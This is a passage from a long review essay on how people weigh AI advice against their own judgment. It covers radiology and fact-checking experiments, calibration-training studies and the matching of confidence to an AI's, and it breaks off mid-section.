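The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which two of the same economists helped to run, suggests the opposite. It involved 227 professional radiologists and 324 old chest X-ray cases from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. They gave the probability that the patient had certain abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared the radiologists'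 answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, yet on average this didn't make them more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but fell when the AI was unsure.

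To find the radiologists' weights, the researchers needed to know what each of them thought of the same patient with and without the AI. That information came from 68 of the 227. Of these, 33 read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it. In the version of the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88. (The fact-checking paper quotes 0.87 for the second figure.)

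The next table applies these weights to the running example of a person who is right 70% of the time. The calculations assume that the two sources are independent and that the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand.

| | Weight on AI | Weight on own evidence | How sure the AI must be before the person follows it | Confidence in a shared answer when the AI is 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
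| Correct use | 1 | 1 | 70% | 90% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 84% | 92% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 | 95% | 75% |

Both groups overrule the AI too often, but for different reasons, as the last column shows. When the AI agrees with them, people with the fact-checkers' weights become slightly too sure because they overrate their own evidence, while people with the radiologists' weights aren't nearly sure enough because they gain so little confidence from the AI's support.

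The two papers also use their terms differently. In the radiology paper, "automation neglect" means giving the AI less weight than oneself. By that definition the fact-checkers would show it too, since they gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves 1.6. The fact-checking paper compares each weight with its correct value, which is necessary to tell AI neglect from overconfidence. By that standard, the radiologists show strong AI neglect and no overconfidence.

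People can give an AI's evidence little weight without having a low opinion of the AI. Before the experiment, the radiologists read about the AI's performance and saw its output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists misunderstood the AI's probabilities or understood them but combined the evidence badly.

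The AI's help sometimes did harm because the radiologists also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm. A person who makes only that mistake moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes their decision, the change is an improvement.

Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist sees a shadow that makes them 60% sure a patient has it. The AI usually gives about 70% for X-rays with such a shadow, but this time it gives 40%. Taken alone, 40% seems to support the abnormality because it is well above 20%. But a radiologist who has already seen the shadow should become less sure, because the AI would normally have given a higher figure. If they treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, they become surer instead. The researchers estimate that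 the AI's prediction, taken alone, pointed the wrong way like this in 22.5% of readings.

Ignoring the overlap between one's own evidence and the AI's is a third source of loss, separate from misjudging either's accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also concludes that ignoring this overlap can make an AI's help harmful. Bennouna and colleagues add that low trust can partly protect people, since they then double-count less of the shared evidence. Persuading radiologists to give the AI more weight could therefore backfire if they still ignored the overlap.

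### Is expertise the reason?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals such as radiologists know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The weights from the two experiments fit this explanation but can't establish it, because the experiments differed in much more than who took part. The fact-checkers learned after every statement whether they and the AI had been right, they knew that the AI was calibrated, and their evidence overlapped little with the AI's. Any of these could explain why they gave the AI nearly the right weight.

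The weights on people's own evidence aren't quite comparable either. In the fact-checking study, "own evidence" means how strong the evidence from a person's unaided judgment actually was. In the radiology study, it means the probability the radiologist gave without the AI, so a radiologist who was equally overconfident with and without the AI would have a weight of 1 and wouldn't count as overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues report that their results hold up when they recalibrate the radiologists' probabilities, so the difference in definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups. But it does make the radiologists' weight of 0.88 weaker evidence that they judge themselves well.

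Other evidence gives little reason to think that experts generally know how good they are. The physicians in Meyer and colleagues' study were almost as confident on cases they nearly always got wrong as on much easier ones. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 chess players with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. The players had official ratings, based on their results, that measure their playing strength, but on average they still claimed to be 89 points better than their ratings. By the standard rating formula, a player with an 89-point advantage would score about 63% against their opponent. The players were judging their overall strength, not single moves, so the result bears only indirectly on how a radiologist judges one scan.

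Differences among the radiologists don't clearly support the idea that expertise makes people distrust advice. If it did, the more experienced radiologists should have gained less from the AI. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Yu and colleagues in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who gained. They also cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, who found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. This matches what Caplin and colleagues found among amateurs guessing ages, and suggests that self-judgment matters for professionals too.

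Amateurs aren't always open to advice, either. Bennouna and colleagues analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. The AI's help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave its evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. That looks closer to the radiologists, whose weight on the AI was 0.30 of their weight on their own evidence, than to the fact-checkers, for whom it was 0.50. However, their statistical model has no separate term for overconfidence, so people who overrated their own evidence would appear to distrust the AI.

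In the same study, how much accuracy people lost through this mistake depended on the AI. Giving the AI's evidence its proper weight would have added about 2.6 points of accuracy with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. People treated the two models much alike, although GPT-4o was stronger and could have helped them more.

The expertise explanation is therefore plausible but untested. Testing it would require experts and amateurs to do the same task with the same AI and feedback, and to give probabilities both with and without the AI's help.

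### Which confidence decides whether people take advice

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, used chess puzzles to study whether people's confidence in themselves or in an AI better predicts whether they accept its advice. Their dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, covers 100 people who each solved 30 puzzles. Participants chose their own move for each puzzle before deciding whether to take the AI's suggestion. Chong and colleagues concluded that self-confidence, not confidence in the AI, determined whether people accepted its suggestions. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) summarises the finding more cautiously, as evidence that self-confidence may matter more.

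In Biswas and colleagues' delegation experiment, by contrast, beliefs about the AI predicted people's choices at least as well as self-confidence did. Both results can be true, because a belief can explain why someone's choices vary only if the belief itself varies. People's self-confidence changes from one chess puzzle to the next, while their opinion of the AI may hardly change. In the delegation experiment, the AI's accuracy differed greatly between tasks, so people had much more reason to change their beliefs about it.

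The judgment that best predicts people's choices may not be the one that causes the most loss. Suppose someone always thinks an AI is 60% accurate when it is 90% accurate. Because this belief never changes, it can't predict when they will accept the AI's advice, and their self-confidence will seem to explain all of their choices. Yet the mistaken belief could be responsible for all of their loss.

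Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, varied both people's accuracy and the AI's. Participants sorted blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck", with an AI that showed how confident it was. Some pictures were almost clear and others nearly unrecognisable. Each participant worked with one of three AIs: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Participants weren't told the AI's accuracy in advance, but they saw the correct answer after every picture.

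In one version of the experiment, 75 people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the other, 60 people saw the AI's answer from the start, and the researchers inferred what each person would have answered alone from how that person and others did on pictures without help. In both versions, people accepted advice more often when they were less sure of themselves, when the AI's confidence was higher, and when they worked with a more accurate AI. So they used their judgments of both themselves and the AI, and they learned roughly how accurate their AI was from its results.

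People also made good use of their own confidence and the AI's when deciding whether to accept advice. Tejeda and colleagues compared people's average policy with randomly generated ones. Each policy set how often to accept advice at every combination of the person's confidence and the AI's. The average policy beat 97% of the random ones with the least accurate AI, 87% with the middle one and 92% with the most accurate. This is a fairly easy test, since many random policies are absurd, such as accepting advice mostly when the AI is unsure and the person is sure. A stronger sign is that people working with the least accurate AI did better than they did alone, although that AI was less accurate than they were. They could do so only by following its advice mainly when that helped.

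Tejeda and colleagues offer two reasons for this success. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they can tell when a picture is too blurred for them, and they learned from constant feedback how reliable the AI's confidence was. The fact-checkers had similar feedback and gave the AI's evidence nearly the right weight, but they still overrated their own. A false statement about an unfamiliar subject can seem clear, with nothing like blur to show people that they might misjudge it.

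## Can people be trained to judge their own accuracy better?

The fact-checkers lost more by overrating their own evidence than by misjudging the AI, so teaching people to judge themselves better is the obvious remedy. Caplin and colleagues left open whether this would help people gain more from an AI. Psychologists have tried to improve calibration since the 1950s, mostly by having people make many probability judgments and then showing them how their confidence compares with their accuracy.

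### The original programme

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested an intensive training program in which people attended 11 sessions and gave 200 probability judgments in each. According to Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, after each session people received a graph of their accuracy at each level of confidence, their Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence, and discussed the results with the researchers for 5 to 10 minutes.

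People's calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The two experiments trained 24 people in total.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest why people might learn this so quickly. A person first has a feeling of certainty and then turns it into a number. People are right more often when they state higher probabilities, so the feeling is informative, and the error may come mainly from turning it into a number. People can correct their numbers as soon as feedback shows them how far off those numbers are.

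### Why single results teach so little

With *outcome feedback*, people learn whether each answer was right. With *performance feedback*, they see a summary that compares their confidence with their accuracy. People can learn almost nothing about their calibration from a single result, since even a perfectly calibrated person will be wrong on one in five of the answers they are 80% sure of. To learn from outcomes alone, they would have to remember the probabilities they gave and tally how often they were right at each level of confidence.

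A summary does this for them, but it has to cover many answers. Suppose someone is 80% sure on average and right 65% of the time in the long run. Over 20 questions, their share of right answers will typically vary by about 11 points either way by chance, which could easily hide much of the 15-point gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Over 200 questions, as in one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions, the share typically varies by only about 3 points.

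Another approach is to give people points for each probability they state. Under a *proper scoring rule*, they score best on average by stating what they believe. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, proposed rules for teaching. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested the Practical scoring rule, a version of the logarithmic rule designed to be more intuitive. One group received outcome feedback. Another also saw a Practical score after every answer and learned at the end of each block of questions whether they were overconfident or underconfident overall. Neither group's calibration improved.

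The ordinary logarithmic rule shows how hard it is to learn from such points. On a two-choice question, let the score be

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{0.5}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the person gave to the answer that turned out to be right. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time but always says 90%. They score 0.59 when they are right and −1.61 when they are wrong, for an average of 0.04. Saying 75% would have averaged 0.13. Their overconfidence costs them 0.09 per question, but luck typically moves the score on one question by about 0.95. They would need hundreds of answers to notice the cost in their points.

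This can't fully explain the failure, because Martin and Mandel's second group also received a summary after each block. Performance feedback has improved calibration in many experiments, but evidently not in all.

### Short courses

Ordinary users of AI will only take training if it's quick. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) tested an app on 153 business students, who each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took under 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence. The study was exploratory, and the researchers estimated the effect by matching similar students, which can't rule out unmeasured differences such as how seriously students took the forecasting.

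Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, give a reason to be careful about calling such reductions an improvement. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course that takes three to four hours. The course combined repeated tests and feedback with two techniques:

- In the *equivalent bet test*, people who say they are 80% sure choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning $1,000 on a wheel with an 80% chance. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence, and if they prefer to bet on their answer, they should raise it.
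- In a *premortem*, people assume that their answer is wrong and explain why.

The tests before and after the course were about city populations. The analysts judged 20 statements true or false and, for 20 other questions, gave a range they were 90% sure contained the right figure. Averaged over both formats, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, which looks nearly perfect.

That average combines overconfidence on the ranges with underconfidence on the true-or-false statements. The published averages and test statistics imply that the analysts' 90% ranges contained the right figure only about 38% of the time before the course and about 74% afterwards. On the true-or-false statements, they started out underconfident by roughly 10 points, and the course increased this to roughly 14. Analysts who improved more on one format didn't tend to improve more on the other.

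Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, whether or not they needed to be. The course materials emphasize overconfidence, and a premortem only produces reasons for doubt. The study had no untrained group, so practice could explain part of the change, but it isn't obvious why practice alone would make people less confident in answers they were already underconfident about.

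After such a course, overconfident people who work with an AI will follow it more often and probably do better, but people who already doubt themselves too much may start giving up answers they should have kept.

### What feedback on confidence leaves uncorrected

Stone and Opel tested whether people learn calibration and resolution separately. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. After the first 100 slides, one group saw graphs of their own calibration and received a few minutes of personal advice. Another group attended a 30-minute art history lecture and practised on 20 of the slides, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The table shows the results for the harder half of the slides, before and after these sessions.

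| | Feedback on confidence | Art history lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Feedback on confidence reduced overconfidence but not the errors that come from not knowing the subject. After the feedback, this group's Brier score was still slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time, and it hadn't improved reliably more than the untrained group's score. The lecture, by contrast, taught people something about art and raised their resolution, but they overestimated how much they had learned. They were as overconfident as before on the hard slides, and their overconfidence on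 the easier ones rose from 4 points to 11.

The resolution figures measure how well people separated later works from earlier ones, so they rise whenever people get more answers right. They don't show that the lecture made anyone better at telling which of their own answers were wrong.

In 2022, Nadia Haddara and Dobromir Rahnev told about half of 518 people whether they were right after every decision in a visual task. This feedback improved calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, so people can learn from single results if they get enough of them. But their confidence didn't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones any better, even after seven days of training.

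An example shows how much this limits the benefit of calibration training. Suppose two people are each right on 60% of hard yes-or-no questions and 90% of easy ones, with equal numbers of each. An AI is right on 78% of both kinds, and its errors are independent of theirs. Each person does best by following the AI on the hard questions and keeping their own answers on the easy ones, which makes them right 84% of the time.

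Suppose two people each say they are 80% sure on half of the questions and 98% sure on the other half, and both are overconfident by 14 points on average. The first is less sure on the hard questions, while the second's confidence varies at random. Training teaches both to lower their confidence by 14 points, and they follow the AI whenever its chance of being right is higher than their lowered confidence.

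| | Confidence tracks difficulty | Confidence varies at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before training | 75% | 75% |
| Right answers after training | 84% | 76.5% |
| Reliance loss after training, in points | 0 | 1.7 |
| Discrimination loss after training, in points | 0 | 5.8 |

Before training, neither person ever follows the AI, so all of their loss is reliance loss. Training removes the first person's loss. The second person starts following the AI, but as often when they shouldn't as when they should, and does worse than if they had always followed it.

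Calibration training can also reduce discrimination loss if it corrects stretched confidence, but it can only help people use the resolution they already have.

### Three experiments on predicting incomes

Ma and colleagues tested whether calibration training helps people who then work with an AI. In all three experiments, people read eight facts about an American, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right on 15 of 20 cases. It was well calibrated on these cases, getting nine of ten right where its confidence averaged 90% and six of ten where it averaged 60%.

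The researchers analyse individual answers by *confidence-correctness matching*. An answer is matched if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They call a mismatched answer overconfident if it is wrong with high confidence and underconfident if it is right with low confidence.

This scheme judges each answer by how it turned out, as do Fregosi and colleagues' labels for an AI's answers. The AI in these experiments was calibrated, yet seven of its 20 answers were mismatched because one high-confidence answer was wrong and six low-confidence answers were right. A perfectly calibrated person would also have mismatches under this scheme, and no training could remove them.

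In the first experiment, 94 people worked with the AI without any training. When they disagreed with it, their final answer was wrong more often if their confidence in their first answer had not matched its accuracy, meaning they had been sure but wrong or unsure but right. This is almost bound to happen when people keep the answers they are sure of and give up the ones they doubt, because in these cases they keep a wrong answer or give up a right one.

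People with larger calibration errors also scored higher on under-reliance and over-reliance, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.34. But these measures count every wrong final answer, even when the person agreed with the AI from the start. People who are bad at predicting incomes will have more wrong answers of both kinds, and the hard-easy effect suggests they will also be more overconfident. Differences in ability could therefore produce both correlations even if calibration had no effect on how people used the AI.

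### Which kind of training worked

The second experiment compared three training methods without an AI. The researchers randomly assigned 241 people to one of the methods or to a control group of 62 who received no training. Everyone judged 10 practice cases and then 20 more.

| Method | What people did | Calibration error compared with control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the Opposite (57 people) | Before stating their confidence, named facts that pointed the other way and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Lower | More mental effort |
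| Thinking in Bets (67 people) | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer | No clear difference | None measured, but it needs real stakes |
| Calibration Status Feedback (55 people) | Judged 20 extra cases beforehand, with feedback on each answer and a summary at the end | Lower | More time, and cases with known answers |

People who had to think the opposite found the task more complex and demanding than everyone else did. They also tended to like it less and be less satisfied, though these differences were less certain. Feedback didn't make the experience worse.

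Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins may have been worth too little to motivate people. At 200 coins to the dollar, the largest possible bet was worth five cents. But the bets also had a flaw that larger stakes wouldn't fix. A right answer won as many coins as a wrong one lost, so anyone who was more than 50% sure would do best on average by betting the maximum. Someone who was 55% sure had the same best bet as someone who was 95% sure, so neither had a financial reason to work out how far above 50% their confidence was. A proper scoring rule would have given them a financial reason to report their confidence accurately.

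The control group was the worst calibrated but rated its confidence as more appropriate than the Think the Opposite and feedback groups rated theirs. People who need calibration training may not realize they need it, so it could be hard to persuade them to take it.

All three methods also made people more accurate. Ma and colleagues think this is because the methods made people think more carefully, which fits the results for the two methods that involved no extra practice. But the feedback group saw the right answers to 20 extra cases before the main task, so they may have learned about incomes as well as about their own accuracy. Getting more answers right would reduce their overconfidence even if they were just as sure as before.

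### Better results with an AI, but not clearly better reliance

The third experiment included the AI again. Fifty-seven people received Calibration Status Feedback and 60 didn't. For each case, people gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision.

The trained group were better calibrated than the untrained group and had less under-reliance, but their over-reliance was not clearly different. Their final answers were also more accurate than the untrained group's. The trained group were more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time, but the untrained group were not.

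The trained group's first answers, given before they saw the AI's, were already right 78% of the time, and seeing the AI's answers didn't significantly improve on that. Under-reliance, as measured here, also falls whenever people get more answers right by themselves. These results therefore don't show that the training taught people when to follow the AI.

A better test is how often people ended up right after first disagreeing with the AI, because that depends on how they chose between the two answers. The training didn't clearly improve this rate. The researchers chose a sample size to detect fairly large effects, so they could have missed a small improvement. Still, most of the training's benefit seems to have come from people getting better at predicting incomes.

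When they disagreed with the AI, the trained group chose the more confident answer more often than the untrained group did. They made fewer errors than the untrained group when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, and more when it didn't. Ma and colleagues describe the extra errors as a side effect that needs a separate remedy. But if both confidences are calibrated, even the best available policy produces some errors of this kind. The AI's matched answers outnumbered its mismatched ones by 13 to 7, and people couldn't tell from the confidence scores which were which.

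### A second test of the same training

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, used the same kind of feedback on the same task, with less encouraging results. In their main experiment, 159 people judged 20 cases and got feedback after each one. They then saw a summary of their calibration and a label of overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated before judging 20 new cases. For the new cases, a third of the people had no AI, a third saw an AI's answer after giving their own, and a third had an AI whose help depended on their label and how they compared with the AI.

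The group without an AI provides the clearest test of what people had learned. Their accuracy was 62.3% during the training and 60.4% afterwards. Of these 53 people, 42 were overconfident during the training and 44 after it.

The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show how these people would have done without feedback. The feedback also began with the first case. If people learned from the first few results, the training phase would already include part of the benefit, and comparing it with the later cases would leave that part out. Even so, most of them remained overconfident after the training.

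Part of the difference from Ma and colleagues' results may come from the choice of cases. Cau and Spano chose equal numbers of people earning above and below $50,000, while Ma and colleagues tried to keep the proportions of the original data, in which most people earned less. Participants in Ma and colleagues' study could have become more accurate just by learning from the feedback to answer "less" more often, which wouldn't have helped participants in Cau and Spano's study.

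Twenty answers are also too few to label a person reliably. Cau and Spano called people well calibrated if their average confidence was within 5 percentage points of their accuracy. Someone who is 60% sure on average, and would be right 60% of the time in the long run, would get the wrong label on 20 questions about half the time by chance alone. Cau and Spano were probably right about most of the people they called overconfident, since 91% of the 128 people in an earlier experiment fell into that group, but their other labels are much less reliable.

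People did better with an AI, but still not as well as the AI itself, which was right 75% of the time. Those who saw its answer after giving their own were right 70.3% of the time, and those with the personalised version 67.1%. People labelled overconfident who saw the AI's answer after their own ended up agreeing with 89% of its right answers and 86% of its wrong ones. They had become much more willing to follow the AI but could barely tell when it was wrong, so their remaining problem was mostly poor discrimination. Their calibration also improved, but mainly because they adopted the AI's answers and its confidence.

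### Helping only the people who overrate themselves

If feedback mainly lowers confidence, it may work best for overconfident people. In 2023, Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju tested a tutorial that showed people their mistakes on logical reasoning questions. People who had overrated themselves judged their performance better afterwards and used an AI's advice more appropriately. But the tutorial could make people who had underrated themselves use the advice less appropriately, much as the analysts' course increased underconfidence where it already existed.

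Another limit, Ma and colleagues point out, is that the tutorial corrects people's opinion of their overall accuracy, but people have to decide case by case whether to follow an AI. Someone who learns that they get 60% of cases right instead of 80% still doesn't know which cases those are.

Personality questionnaires might help identify who needs training. Cau and Spano measured *actively open-minded thinking*, a willingness to consider evidence against one's favoured beliefs and to take other people's opinions seriously. In the main task, high scorers were right 68% of the time and low scorers 63%. Among overconfident people who had an AI's help, high scorers agreed with it 89% of the time and low scorers 79%. High scorers followed more of the AI's good advice, but they may also have followed more of its bad advice.

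Cau and Spano also measured *need for cognition*, or how much people enjoy effortful thinking. People who scored high and people who scored low both got about 65% of their answers right, but the high scorers thought they had got about 72% right and the low scorers about 66%.

Martin and Mandel found that more open-minded people were better calibrated overall but didn't improve more than others during training.

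### Do the gains last and carry over to other tasks?

Most of these experiments tested people almost immediately after training. Stone and Opel's students judged the new slides in the same two-hour session, and half of the intelligence analysts took their second test within a day of finishing the course. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' forecasting contest lasted 11 weeks. The best sign that training can have a lasting effect comes from a three-year forecasting tournament on world events. Don Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that trained forecasters in the tournament were less overconfident. Those forecasters kept making predictions and finding out what happened, so the tournament doesn't show how long the effect would last without practice.

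The evidence that training carries over to other tasks is mixed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvements on several related kinds of probability judgment and none on two others. The intelligence analysts practised on general knowledge, and their course improved their ranges for city populations but made their true-or-false judgments on that same new subject worse. They seem to have carried over the advice to be less sure, which only helps people who are too sure.

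If an AI takes over the easy cases, the person is left with harder ones and may become overconfident again, even if training had made them well calibrated on the old mixture. They would need feedback on the harder cases, which requires known answers. In breast screening, some missed cancers are found only years later. Readers of the scans could instead get feedback on old cases with known outcomes, as long as those cases are as hard as the ones they now see.

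Even perfect training might not add much accuracy, since the fact-checkers would have gained less than two points from losing all of their overconfidence.

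## How does seeing an AI's confidence change people's confidence in themselves?

Training people with exercises and feedback requires many questions with known answers. Many AI systems already attach a probability to every answer, and seeing those probabilities might change how sure people are of their own answers without any training. Whether that helps depends on whether their confidence rises or falls.

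When two people answer a series of questions together, their stated confidence usually becomes more similar, which psychologists call *confidence matching*. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) report in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* that the less confident partner's confidence usually rises more than the other's falls. Matching works well for two people of similar ability, because neither wins every disagreement just by sounding surer. It helps less when one partner is much more accurate, as is often the case when one of them is an AI.

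### Before, during and after working with an AI

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people match their confidence to an AI's too. In the study, 270 people predicted incomes, the task Ma and colleagues used, in three stages of 40 cases each. People worked alone in the first and third stages. In the second, they gave their own answer and confidence for each case and then saw the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of these cases and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated overall. People were right about 64% of the time throughout.

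For each stage, the researchers measured how far a person's average self-confidence was from 80.4%. This distance shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when people worked with the AI. After the AI was gone, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. People always stated their own confidence before seeing the AI's, so they can't simply have copied it.

Half of the participants learned after every case whether they had been right. The gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.32 standard deviations in the second stage, compared with 0.53 for people without feedback. In the third stage, the figures were 0.18 and 0.41, and the 0.18 was no longer statistically significant. Feedback probably weakened the effect because people kept seeing how often they were wrong.

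The AI's role made no detectable difference to the shift in people's self-confidence towards the AI's. A third of the participants made the final decision with the AI as an adviser. For another third, the more confident answer automatically became the final decision. The rest only watched while the AI decided, and their self-confidence also moved towards the AI's.

### Why matching an AI can worsen calibration

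Suppose a person is right with probability $p$ and has average self-confidence $s$, and the AI's average confidence is $c$. If the person moves a share $w$ of the way towards the AI, then

$$\text{new overconfidence} = (s - p) + w\,(c - s)$$

Someone who is right 64% of the time and 74% sure is overconfident by 10 points. If their confidence moves halfway toward that of an AI that is 80% sure, and their accuracy stays the same, their overconfidence rises to 13 points. The same shift would reduce overconfidence from 26 points to 21 for someone equally accurate who starts out 90% sure.

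Most participants were like the person who is 74% sure. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI. The other 44 were underconfident. Underconfident people benefit at first when their confidence moves towards the AI's, but they can become overconfident if it moves too far.

Higher self-confidence also makes people less willing to follow the AI. If errors are independent, an AI that is right 80% of the time is right in 69% of its disagreements with someone who is right 64% of the time. A person who is 74% sure of their own answers would expect the AI to be right in only 58% of those disagreements, and one who is 77% sure would expect 54%. Seeing a confident AI could therefore lead people to overrule it more.

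Li and colleagues support their account with correlations that are partly true by definition. Among overconfident people who were less sure than the AI, those whose confidence was closest to the AI's had the largest calibration errors. But if two such people are equally accurate, the one whose confidence is closer to the AI's 80% must be more overconfident. A better sign of harm is that more accurate people were slightly more confident in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17) but not clearly so in the second and third (0.06 and 0.03), though this drop could be partly chance.

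The experiment's main weakness is that everyone saw the same AI and no group went without one. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so if practice alone made them more confident, they would still appear to be moving toward the AI's level. Some people who started out more confident than the AI did become less confident, but people with unusually high averages in one stage tend to have lower ones in the next, even without an AI's influence.

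### Does a partner's confidence cause the change?

Answering this question requires an experiment that varies the partner's confidence. In *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung did this with computer-generated partners that participants believed were other people. Participants made judgments, such as which of two boxes held more dots, first with one partner and then with another. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one was about 67% sure on average and the other about 92%.

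In two experiments, with 29 and 59 people, participants were more confident when they had the more confident partner. The difference was 4.5 and 5.7 points without feedback, and about 7.5 points in a version with feedback where the more confident answer counted for both partners. In that version, people had a reason to raise their stated confidence regardless of how confident they felt, since otherwise their partner would always decide.

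To test whether people felt surer or only reported higher confidence, the researchers sometimes let them look at an easier version of the picture before giving a final answer. People who feel surer should want this less often. Without feedback, people with the confident partner tended to ask for it less, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. In the version with the joint decision, there was no such tendency. So people may feel surer in some settings and only report higher confidence in others.

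A partner's confidence changed how sure people said they were, but it didn't change how well their confidence separated their right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures this separation, was 0.66 or 0.67 with either partner.

An AI's advice might also change people's confidence in themselves even when the AI doesn't show how confident it is. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 300 people planned four events, and about half, chosen at random, received an AI's advice on the second and third. The researchers conclude that receiving advice made people more confident in their own planning. The evidence for this is mixed. The two groups' self-confidence after planning didn't differ overall, but people's confidence before planning predicted their confidence afterwards less closely if they had received advice. *The Differential Effects of AI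 Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that sometimes declined to answer, and found no evidence that this changed how confident people were in their own answers before they saw its advice.

### One AI shown in three ways

If people's confidence moves towards an AI's, a less confident AI might correct their overconfidence. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 people who had no medical training. Participants judged the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a *blast*, an immature cell. Having too many blasts can be a sign of cancer. Participants knew that half the cells were blasts.

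After seeing 40 examples, participants judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100, but saw an AI's prediction after each one instead of the right answer. Finally, they judged new images without feedback or AI, and the accuracy of their probabilities determined their chance of winning a $4 bonus.

The AI was an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. It had learned to predict the average probability that skilled human annotators gave each cell, so it was about as unsure as people are, although it was much more accurate than the novices. The researchers randomly assigned 100 participants to each of three displays:

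- The *conservative* display showed the AI's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for an AI this accurate.
- The *recalibrated* display showed probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy. More than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%.
- The *category* display said only "blast" or "non-blast".

All three displays favoured the same answer for every image, so they differed only in how much certainty they showed. The table compares people's judgments before they saw the AI with their unaided judgments afterwards.

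| | Conservative | Recalibrated | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (0 is best) | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.067 → 0.067 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.206 → 0.159 | 0.208 → 0.216 | 0.214 → 0.215 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.058 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 0.047 → 0.052 |
| Right answers | 70% → 74% | 69% → 72% | 67% → 70% |

Only the conservative display improved calibration, and it worked clearly better than either of the others. The well-calibrated display worked no better than bare categories.

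Putting these figures into Murphy's formula, with an uncertainty term of 0.25, gives approximate Brier scores. The group that saw the conservative display improved from about 0.255 to 0.223, while the other two groups finished at about 0.257 and 0.265. Only the conservative group finished with a better score than it would have got by answering 50% every time.

Resolution rose in the conservative group, but not clearly more than in the other groups. Its estimated advantage over the recalibrated group was 0.008 (plausible range −0.001 to 0.017), so a small extra gain is possible. As in Stone and Opel's study, resolution here measures how well people separated the two kinds of cell, not how well they separated their own right answers from their wrong ones.

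### Measuring over-extremity

Reliability measures how large calibration errors are but not what kind they are. To find that out, Hegeman and colleagues used the *linear-in-log-odds model*. If $x$ is the probability of a blast that a person states, the model estimates how often such cells really are blasts:

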